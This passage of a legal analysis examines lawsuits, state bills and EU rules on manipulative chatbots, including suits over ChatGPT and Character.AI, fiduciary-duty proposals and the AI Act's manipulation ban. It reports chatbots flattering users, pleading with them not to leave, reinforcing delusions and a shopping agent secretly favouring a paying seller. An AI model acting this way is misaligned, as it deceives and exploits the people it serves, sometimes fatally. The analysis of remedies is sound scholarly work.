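Lawyers filed seven more suits in California that November, alleging that ChatGPT created dependency through five features: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Many of these features also make the product useful. A jury would find it easier to condemn sycophancy than memory, which spares users from having to explain a medical condition every time.

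The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines'. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, who can manage the evidence and decide shared legal questions once, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and another plaintiff opposed it. Families with a strong or advanced case may lose time waiting for others.

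The lawyers' request for coordination included eight of the suits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the lawyers' breakdown of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so the problem affects adults as well as children.

One of the twelve concerns someone who was not the user. A former tech worker killed his mother and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the man's own estate is suing in federal court, which has let that case continue alongside the state one. Product law often protects bystanders as well as buyers, while a claim based on the trust between a user and an adviser would have more trouble covering the mother.

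Progress has been slow. By August 2026 the cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, and Microsoft was also a defendant. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together. The court has apparently not yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or was defective.

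On 14 October 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI, private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, describes three of the suits. Mathias Habib was 15 and had no history of mental illness. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived, say that months of manipulation left them with AI-induced psychosis.

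The lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated proceeding. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

Some suits of this kind don't involve manipulation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. If they are right, she died because of bad advice, which need not have bypassed her judgement. Product law treats both kinds of case alike, so a family that can prove the product was dangerous doesn't have to prove manipulation.

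### Is it protected speech?

Character.AI argued in its motion in Garcia that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The think tank AEI, which includes the passage in an analysis, thinks a large body of precedent supports this argument. For example, courts have refused to hold the makers of violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons liable for what players did.

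In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE sided with the company. It argued that the issue matters well beyond companion apps because people now use AI to find information and communicate. If AI output had no protection, a state could perhaps penalise a chatbot for criticising the governor.

The law professor Eric Goldman attacked Conway's ruling more directly in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog. He argued that stringing words together is speech, so the only real question is who is speaking. He also called the line between an app's design and its expression "illusory", since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does.

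The suicide safeguard shows why this last objection is a good one. Breaking character changes the chatbot's words in response to the user's words, so it is hard to separate from content, even though it sounds like a design feature. Age checks and break reminders are easier to separate. A cautious plaintiff would lead with those and describe the safeguard as a missing function of the app, like a missing smoke alarm.

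Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites. The decision makes Goldman's argument much weaker, though it doesn't settle what a state may require of chatbots.

Plaintiffs can also accept that the output is speech and argue that the law may still punish it. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. The First Amendment did not protect her, and it would be odd if it gave a company more protection for a chatbot that did the same. This argument works best when a chatbot explicitly encourages suicide, and would be much harder to make if the chatbot merely agreed with everything a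 depressed person said.

### Section 230 and the other defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, so people generally can't sue Facebook over a user's post. OpenAI invoked it against the Raines, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

Section 230 immunity may not protect OpenAI, because it doesn't cover a company that is responsible even in part for creating the content, and nobody else wrote ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could argue that its model recombines what other people have written and responds to what the user types, but that also describes most human authors. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection.

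A service whose users write the characters has a better argument, because some of the content comes from those users. Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data.

The speech defence is also in tension with Section 230, because a company that calls the output its own speech will find it harder to claim that someone else provided it. Goldman noticed that the Garcia defendants avoided this problem by relying on their users' right to receive speech, without saying who was speaking.

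Another defence is that a chatbot is a service. Goldman thinks that product liability should apply only to physical goods. Conway responded by looking at the particular defect, as several judges have done with social media. In March 2026, verdicts in state courts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Even if OpenAI won this argument, it would defeat only the strict liability claims, because people can still sue a service provider for negligence.

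OpenAI also blames the way Adam used ChatGPT. The chatbot's terms of use barred teenagers from using it without a parent's permission and anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. But the misuse defence generally covers only uses that a maker could not reasonably foresee, and OpenAI evidently foresaw these uses, since it wrote rules against them.

The company's most serious argument is that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, as PC Gamer reports. It has also said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Under tort law, a defendant must take victims as they are, so a driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for all the fractures. A company that knows vulnerable people use its product can't treat their vulnerability as a surprise. But this rule applies only after the family proves that the product helped cause the harm.

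### Proving that the chatbot caused the death

If the person would have died anyway, the chatbot did not cause the death. The family must show that the defect was probably a substantial factor, which takes evidence of both general and specific causation. General causation means that chatbots with this defect can lead people to harm themselves, and specific causation means that one did so in this case.

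For general causation, the ideal evidence would compare similar people who used different versions of a chatbot. If a defect multiplies the risk of a harm by R, the share of the affected users who owe their injury to the defect is

(R − 1) / R.

This reaches one half when R is 2, so some courts look for a doubling of the risk. For the shopping chatbot with the hidden instruction, R was only about 1.07.

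Deaths are too rare for ordinary experiments. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a study would need to follow about 170,000 people in each group for a year. No ethics board would allow researchers to assign people to the dangerous version. A provider could compare users who received an update at different times, but it would have to link its records to health data. For AI-induced psychosis, Treyger and colleagues thought the evidence was too limited to show that chatbots are the cause.

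People in distress seek out chatbots, so if heavy users turn out to be more suicidal than other people, their distress may have caused the heavy use.

Specific causation is easier in one respect, because there is usually a record of the conversations. A lawyer can see when a boy first mentioned suicide, whether his plans became more definite after particular replies, and whether the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents. Experts could also give a safer model the conversation up to the first warning sign and show how it would have replied. They couldn't test how the boy would have responded, so the jury would still have to judge that.

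Psychiatrists would also look at the rest of his life, including his medical records, school, friends and other online activity. The Habib case may be stronger here than the Raines', because Mathias's family says police found no emotional or family cause for his death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a harder case, in which the company can point to a diagnosis. The man's lawyers would have to show that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, perhaps by comparing this episode with earlier ones.

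A failure-to-warn claim requires evidence that someone would have heeded the warning. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed, although Goldman questioned whether a warning would have reached a mother who didn't use the app.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Legislators can require safeguards before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws to require them for chatbots that form relationships with users. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) explains that the law covers systems that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots and ordinary voice assistants. OpenAI could dispute whether the law covers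 ChatGPT, since many people use it as a tool, though some use it as a friend.

An operator must do the following:

- **Disclosure:** tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- **Crisis protocol:** maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service.
- **Minors:** tell known minors that the chatbot is an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.
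- **Reporting:** from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many crisis referrals it has made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to comply, legal fees, and their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps people whose losses are hard to price. The crisis protocol also helps in an ordinary product liability case, because a family can point to a safeguard the law already required instead of proposing an alternative design.

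The law does little about manipulation itself. An early version would have restricted rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that restriction. A companion chatbot that begs users not to leave might still comply fully if it tells them it is a program and reminds teenagers to take breaks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots met certain conditions.

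New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders, but only the attorney general can enforce it. VanDruff and colleagues counted similar bills in seven other states by January 2026.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, which passed in 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, addresses the farewell problem much more directly. It forbids operators to use manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as having a chatbot simulate loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave. Jessie's plea would break this rule if the user was a minor, and nobody would have to show that the user stayed. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, due to take effect at the same time, lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation, as California's law does.

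### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revision of its 1985 Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules. But a software update that substantially changes a product can make it count as new, so a company that gives an existing app a new model may bring the app under the new directive.

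The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so Europe avoids the American argument over whether it is one. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so companies will probably argue that a chatbot's replies are information. European courts may then draw much the same line between design and content as Conway did.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for and how people can foreseeably use it. For a companion app, this could mean considering lonely people who come to depend on it. A company can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe at release if an update under its control caused the defect.

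Victims can claim for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Someone could claim for a diagnosed depressive illness even without a physical injury, but probably not for a month of misery after a chatbot shamed them.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the link or both, provided the victim shows they are likely. The company can then try to rebut these presumptions. These rules could help a great deal in cases about language models, because nobody can trace exactly why a model wrote a particular sentence, but they help less with showing why a person acted on it.

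### Who pays and what a court can order

Several businesses may have contributed to one chatbot, and a plaintiff will often sue all of them.

| Party | When it may be responsible |
|---|---|
| Provider | It designed the model or the app, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT |
| Deployer | It sold a product built on somebody else's model, or added the dangerous instructions |
| Supplier of the model or other parts | Its part was defective, or it helped build the part into a defective product |
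| Investor or parent company | It did more than own shares, for example by knowingly helping to release a dangerous product |
| Founders and executives | They took part in the wrongdoing themselves, or misused the company to avoid responsibility |

Garcia also sued Google, alleging that its engineers had built the underlying model, that it had refused on safety grounds to release an earlier chatbot, and that it then supplied Character.AI's computing power. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Conway let Garcia pursue Google both as a maker of component parts and for aiding the alleged wrongdoing. Conway also gave the founders another chance to argue that a Florida court had no power over them.

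Goldman worried that this reasoning would make every company that supplies a model liable for whatever others build with it, and that providers would then stop supplying outsiders. The worry is probably overstated, since Conway relied on allegations that Google had helped to integrate the technology and knew of the danger. But the supplier's liability can matter a great deal to victims, because a judgment against a company with few assets may be worth very little. Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal had left Character.AI a shell.

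Under the EU directive, a victim can sue the maker of the product or of a defective component. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a business that builds a companion app from that software is not.

The usual remedy is money, which can cover medical bills, lost income and the loss of a relative. American juries can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Courts can also order changes. In April 2026, a California judge told OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Orders about the product itself are harder to write, partly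 because the product changes so quickly. The coordinated cases, for example, mostly concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired.

Lawsuits can also change products without a court order. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was also under pressure from regulators, so the change can't be attributed to the suit alone.

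### Manipulation that leaves no injury

Most people who use a manipulative chatbot will never have a product liability case. A person who reads a chatbot's plea to stay and remains for half a minute has suffered no injury that a court would recognise. The same is true of a person who spends every evening with a companion chatbot and slowly loses touch with friends, unless a doctor can diagnose a condition.

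American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses either, and the EU directive doesn't cover them. The woman who spent $400 on a sleep supplement would have to use consumer law or contract law, unless the tablets made her ill.

Garcia's claim for unjust enrichment might have avoided this problem, because in principle a user could bring such a claim without a physical injury. She argued that Character.AI had unfairly profited from her son's subscription fees and personal data, and Conway let that claim continue too. Goldman replied that almost every company keeps customers' data and uses it to attract more business, so courts are unlikely to take the idea very far.

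Companies also escape liability for small harms spread over many people, because few lawyers will take a case worth $20. A class action can combine these claims, but only if the users' situations are similar enough, which is hard to show when a chatbot says something different to each user.

The largest gap in the product safety approach is manipulation that changes only what a person believes. If a chatbot keeps reinforcing a man's distrust of his doctor until he stops taking his tablets and has a stroke, he may have a claim. If he keeps taking them but no longer believes anything his doctor tells him, he has no claim, though the chatbot has manipulated him in the same way.

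## Treating it as a breach of loyalty to the user

People who see AI manipulation as a breach of loyalty want to make the company behind a chatbot a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act for the benefit of anyone who relies on the chatbot. The company could then breach its duty without injuring the user, just as a lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side betrays the client even if the client wins the case.

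### Why the law demands loyalty

Patients can't easily check a doctor's advice. Erickson points out that a doctor who owed them no loyalty could sell them costly treatments that did nothing, and they would have no way of knowing. A contract wouldn't protect them, because nobody can list in advance every decision the doctor will face. The law therefore gives doctors a general duty to act in the patient's interest. Lawyers and trustees owe similar duties for similar reasons.

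This duty requires more than power over someone's welfare. Employers have plenty of that power over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. Lange explains that courts also look for an undertaking, in which one person has promised or implied that they will act in the other's interest, and the other has reasonably relied on this. A trustee gives the undertaking by accepting the job. In less formal cases, a court has to look at how the relationship developed.

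Lange argues that the design of a chatbot can amount to an undertaking by its provider to be loyal to users. A companion app that expresses concern and remembers what people confide encourages them to rely on it. The provider controls the app's training, memory and personality, and users can't inspect any of them. A disclaimer in the terms of service might not protect the provider, since courts can hold a fiduciary to an undertaking even if the contract denies it.

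The undertaking is stronger if the system offers sensitive advice or companionship, encourages people to confide in it, and is meant for repeated use. A companion app would clearly qualify, while a tool that someone uses once probably wouldn't. Lange thinks that a general assistant also qualifies once someone has used it for months and shared many personal details with it. Judges may be slower to accept this, because a friendly tone doesn't necessarily amount to an undertaking. Replika would find that harder to argue, because it promises a companion that "truly cares".

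### What the four duties would forbid

Lange lists four duties: loyalty, care, candour and good faith.

A company that owes its users loyalty may not put its own interests, or a third party's, ahead of theirs. It can still make a profit, but whether it is loyal depends largely on what it trains its chatbot to achieve. Training on evidence that users are better off creates no conflict of interest. Users' approval is a less reliable measure of their interests, and relying on it is at first a lapse of care. It becomes disloyal if the company learns that approval is misleading and continues because correcting the problem would reduce engagement. Training a chatbot to increase how long people stay or how much they spend creates a conflict from the start. On this account, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o looks more like carelessness than disloyalty, since the company withdrew it within days.

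A company breaches the duty of loyalty by making decisions under a conflict of interest, even if no one is harmed. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from, and is in breach even if the venture succeeds. Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict if they can. Otherwise they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and if that fails, give up the activity. An AI company might try to neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour, and by having outsiders review its training. Lange thinks this is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because engagement is often what the model learns to increase.

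The duty of care requires a company to make competent decisions and to inform itself. People who read their own conversations one message at a time may not notice that they have drifted into a delusion over several months, but the company could spot the pattern across many users. If it could look for such patterns and doesn't, it is in breach even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. It may limit what it sees to protect users' privacy, but not to keep itself ignorant. Lange acknowledges that this duty also gives companies more power, because they must watch users more closely.

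Under a duty of candour, a company must not mislead users about the relationship or change it without telling them. Lange cites a study of a companion app which found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved. Under this duty, the company would have had to give users advance notice, reasons and time to leave. The duty also applies within conversations. Warning people at sign-up that a chatbot tends to flatter them isn't enough, because they forget it or assume the latest compliment is an exception.

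Good faith concerns the reasons for a decision. Suppose a company makes its chatbot argue with users more because it thinks this would be good for them. It expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance, so it is neither disloyal nor secretive. Lange would still call this a breach if the company imposed its own idea of what was good for users without their agreement. Similarly, a trustee mustn't invest the trust's money according to her own ideology.

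The duties of loyalty and good faith could also cover political steering, which consumer law mostly misses. But under the duty of good faith, a company that made an established chatbot less flattering might have to justify the change to users who had enjoyed the flattery, even if it made the change for their own good.

### From personal data to conversations

The idea began as a way to protect privacy. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) wanted to stop online companies from abusing people's data without violating the companies' right to free speech. American law already punishes lawyers who reveal clients' secrets, even though revealing a secret is speech. If online companies had a similar relationship with their users, the law could limit them in similar ways.

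Balkin and Zittrain argued that these companies resemble older fiduciaries because people can hardly do without them and because the companies can watch their users much more easily than users can watch them. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) also emphasised that companies use personal data to predict and control what people do, a point closer to the problem of manipulation.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog focus on self-dealing. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they argue that technology companies have so much control over "what we see and click" that exploiting people has become a major part of the internet's business model. They propose a "no conflict" rule, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020). The rule makes a duty of loyalty more useful against manipulation, because a company can steer its users even while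 keeping all their secrets.

The 2026 papers by Erickson and Lange apply the duty of loyalty to chatbots. Erickson bases the duty on humanlike design that suggests understanding or expertise, rather than on the data a company holds. A chatbot with no data about a new user could therefore owe her loyalty if it presented itself as an adviser. It would have to admit uncertainty and gently challenge her impulses, even if she preferred agreement.

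Lange covers only extended relationships but works out the duties in more detail. The paper is mainly about how companies should organise themselves, so a litigator would have to develop the legal argument further.

### A recommendation that someone paid for

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds one offer at $450 and another at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never hear about the cheaper offer.

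A human agent who did this would have broken agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that this law forbids agents to profit from a client's transactions, help the other side, compete with the client, or use the client's confidential information for their own or a third party's purposes. Software can't owe legal duties, so the duty would have to fall on the company.

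Suppose the seller pays the company $30 for the sale. If the company hides the payment, the user could complain of both deception and disloyalty. Hiding the payment probably misleads a reasonable consumer about something that matters, and the company has put its $30 ahead of the user's $25.

Suppose the agent first says, clearly and truthfully, "This seller pays us a commission." The deception claim mostly disappears, but the loyalty claim remains because the agent still chose the purchase to serve the company's interest. Clients can consent to a conflict of interest only if they know all the important facts, and even then the agent must treat them fairly. This user would need to know about the $425 offer, and few people would agree to pay $25 more for the same thing.

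Finally, suppose the same notice comes from a companion chatbot that the user has confided in every evening for a year. The deception claim is still fairly weak, but her consent means even less, because she may worry about disappointing the companion or trust it more than the notice. People who recognize manipulation often follow the advice anyway.

Erickson gives more weight to disclosure than Lange does. Erickson would let a chatbot deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, eliminating it or, if it was serious enough, declining to answer. Lange wants the company to remove the conflict or keep it from influencing the answer. Lange's approach protects dependent users better, but would prevent many sponsored recommendations that some people might find useful.

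A chatbot that openly works for a shop is different, because customers expect it to promote the shop's products. Riedl and Desai describe an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a seller's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about the seller's own. But the February 2025 version of the rules also required models to put the platform's and the business's instructions before the user's, so an agent that claimed to work for the shopper could follow a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers.

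### How advertising in chatbots works

In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to help choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said the advertisements would be labeled and appear below the answers, and that advertisers would not influence the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

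Separating advertisements from answers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company still earns more when people keep talking, because it can show them more advertisements. Meta's approach doesn't change the answers, but it uses what people confide for the company's own purposes. Agency law forbids this unless the client agrees. A legal duty of loyalty would also make it harder for companies to replace one advertising policy with another, as they can now.

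Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, wants the law to separate commercial conversations from personal ones and ban undisclosed promotion in companion chats. People who talk to a companion reasonably think they are in a relationship, not a commercial exchange. Figueroa concedes that the economic harm in any one conversation looks trivial but argues that it becomes significant at scale. The ban would also protect people who pay for their companion. It would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because an investigator would only have to find the promotion and check for a disclosure. But it wouldn't help a dependent user who had seen the disclosure.

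### Objections

The best-known critique of Balkin's proposal is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports critics' argument that the information fiduciary model conflicts with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so critics doubt that they could also put users first. But a duty to users would be another law for directors to obey, as they must even when breaking the law would be profitable. Investment firms already owe duties to their clients while having shareholders of their own.

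The critics' stronger point is the practical one that a company whose income depends on engagement has a reason to offer as little loyalty as it can get away with. Older professions have this problem too, since a surgeon can earn more by operating. The law responds with specific bans, such as the American ban on paying doctors to refer patients for treatment covered by federal health programmes. A general duty of loyalty for chatbots would probably need similar bans to support it.

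Another criticism is that loyalty is too vague to enforce. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, reply that legislators can add specific rules for five activities: collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. Judges have also spent several centuries working out what loyalty means for trustees, but they have had little chance to do so for chatbots, and companies would have to guess in the meantime. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2024), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, accept that some uncertainty remains about what the duty should require.

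Khan and Pozen also feared that the model would legitimise the companies' business. They thought it might encourage "an enervating complacency" about platforms' power and lead people to give up on stronger regulation. They had some reason to worry. After a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill based on Balkin's idea, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse it, according to Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*.

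Lange proposes the duties in addition to regulation and competition policy, and warns that companies might adopt the recommended procedures without removing the conflict. Khan and Pozen would be right to suspect a version that only required disclosure, but a strict version would hardly suit the industry, because it would force some companies to stop training chatbots on engagement.

The duty could also make chatbots paternalistic. If someone asks which vape to buy, a chatbot that must serve their best interests might refuse to say. Erickson thinks it should answer and mention the risks, much as a good adviser would, and refuse only extreme requests. A person's own interests can also conflict, as when someone wants to talk until 3 a.m. and will regret it at work. The company doesn't have to decide which of these interests matters more, because loyalty mainly requires it to keep its own income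 out of the decision.

Loyalty is harder when a chatbot serves millions of people who want opposing things. A tenant and a landlord might both ask it how to negotiate the same rent. Agency law would generally stop a human agent from helping both without their consent, and Lange leaves the problem for later work. Law firms turn away the second client or ask both to agree, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't realistically do. A provider could still keep the two conversations separate, give both people equally good advice and refuse payment to favour either. That is less than a lawyer owes a client, but it would prevent the kind of steering that most resembles manipulation.

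### Making the company give up its profit

Courts can make disloyal fiduciaries hand over what they gained, even if the client lost nothing. In the English case of Andrews v Ramsay (1903), a man hired agents to sell his property, and they secretly took £20 from the buyer. He recovered the £20 and then got back the £50 he had paid them in commission. Kolt quotes the judge's explanation: "A principal is entitled to have an honest agent".

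This remedy would help in the case of the shopping chatbot. Its hidden instruction led 200,000 of a product's 3.2 million buyers to spend an extra $20, but none of those 200,000 could prove that it had changed their choice. Suppose the product's maker paid the chatbot's company $5 for each sale, or $16 million in total. If the company owed its users a duty of loyalty, a court could order it to give up the commissions without working out which buyers the instruction had influenced.

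The company would argue that it should surrender only the $1 million it earned from the extra 200,000 sales. But in Andrews v Ramsay, the agents had to give up everything they had earned from the sale. That rule would cost the company four times what its customers lost, so it would be a much stronger deterrent than refunds.

A single buyer would still be suing over $5, so the remedy needs a class action or a public enforcer. The remedy also does little for people who lose something other than money. If a companion app's plea to stay keeps a free user talking for another half-minute, the company may earn only a fraction of a cent, so a court order to remove the plea would be more useful.

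### Bills that would create the duty

No American state appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty for chatbots, but legislators in at least two have proposed one. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, from 2025, would bar companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with "trusting parties' best interests", according to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*. The bill also contains separate duties for emergencies and emotional dependence. *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) explains that chatbots dealing substantially with health information would also need a state licence.

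The think tank ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) criticised the North Carolina proposal, calling such measures more sweeping and restrictive than rules that require disclosures or involve mental health professionals. The bill was still at the introduction stage in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), proposed by a state senator, would also add a duty of loyalty for chatbots to a different bill.

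Virginia's proposal got further, passing the state Senate in 2026 before legislators carried it over to 2027. As introduced, Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) would impose a "duty of loyalty" on companies whose chatbots have at least a million monthly users and are likely to attract minors. Those companies would have to look for signs that any user was becoming emotionally dependent and take reasonable steps to reduce that dependence. But the ban on features that put the company's or a third party's interests first protects only minors, so an adult would have no loyalty claim over the $450 purchase.

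The Virginia bill allows civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. People harmed by a violation could sue for their actual losses, and for punitive damages in the worst cases. The bill doesn't mention surrender of profits, the remedy that best suits a breach of loyalty. A legislator using the bill as a model could add that remedy and extend the conflict rule to adults.

Other chatbot laws overlap with the duty of loyalty without naming it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the twelve laws enacted by September 2026 mostly deal with disclosure, minors, crises and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Washington's ban on using guilt or loneliness to keep minors talking comes closest to a loyalty rule. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a New Jersey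 bill introduced in October 2026 treats chatbots as products but would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling. That restriction would limit one kind of self-dealing without requiring anyone to prove a relationship of trust.

### People the chatbot never served

Companies would owe loyalty only to the people they serve, which leaves out many victims of outside attackers. Members of the Reddit forum, for example, never asked the researchers' AI accounts for advice. If a seller's fake reviews mislead a chatbot, the seller owed the user only honesty, though the chatbot's provider might have breached its duty of care by ignoring a known weakness.

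A foreign intelligence service that befriended soldiers through its own companion app would fit the theory better, because it would have invited their trust and then betrayed it. But a court would struggle to make the service pay damages.

Lange also leaves open who, if anyone, owes these duties when people run a model on their own computers. When someone downloads a companion model, there may be no company monitoring the conversations or deciding how to change the model. If the model learned in training to plead with users who want to leave, it will keep doing so until the user changes or deletes it.

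## How European and Chinese law combine the approaches

When someone runs a companion model at home, there may be no company to hold to a duty of loyalty. In the European Union, a business that released the model could still be fined, because the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has no exemption for free, open-source software. The ban's enforcement system comes from product safety law, and its idea of a distorted decision comes from consumer law. Another part of the Act treats manipulation much as a security team would. China covers both user protection and national security in a single set of rules for chatbots that offer emotional companionship.

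### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 lists uses of AI that have been illegal in the EU since 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an authority must establish four things:

1. A provider puts an AI system on the EU market or into service, or somebody uses it there.
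2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

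The ban covers almost any commercial chatbot offered in the EU, including free ones. A deployer who uses a chatbot to manipulate people can break the ban even if the provider's contract forbids such use. The Commission also expects providers to build safeguards into a general-purpose chatbot before releasing it.

In the Commission's reading, the ban can apply to manipulative techniques that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it, despite the word "purposefully" in the text. However, the Commission would excuse manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. The ban may therefore work somewhat like negligence law, with the two sides arguing about the provider's precautions.

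The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so the maker of a companion app couldn't defend a message pleading with users to stay just by arguing that the plea was obvious.

To decide whether a technique distorts behaviour, authorities use a test from EU unfair practices law that considers the technique's effect on an average member of the targeted group. If a chatbot tailors its approach to each user, they may consider its effect on a particular person instead. They can act before anyone is injured. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The chatbot would break the ban if some users were likely to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider had not taken proper precautions.

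Most complaints about chatbots would probably fail the requirement of significant harm. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count, and authorities should consider how severe and long-lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up. A bruise would normally be too minor, as would, surely, losing half a minute to Jessie's plea.

In the Commission's examples, the ban may cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover a companion app whose humanlike design keeps users more engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Two such apps could look almost the same to an outsider. They differ in what happens to users over several months, and the company may be the only one with records of that.

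### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

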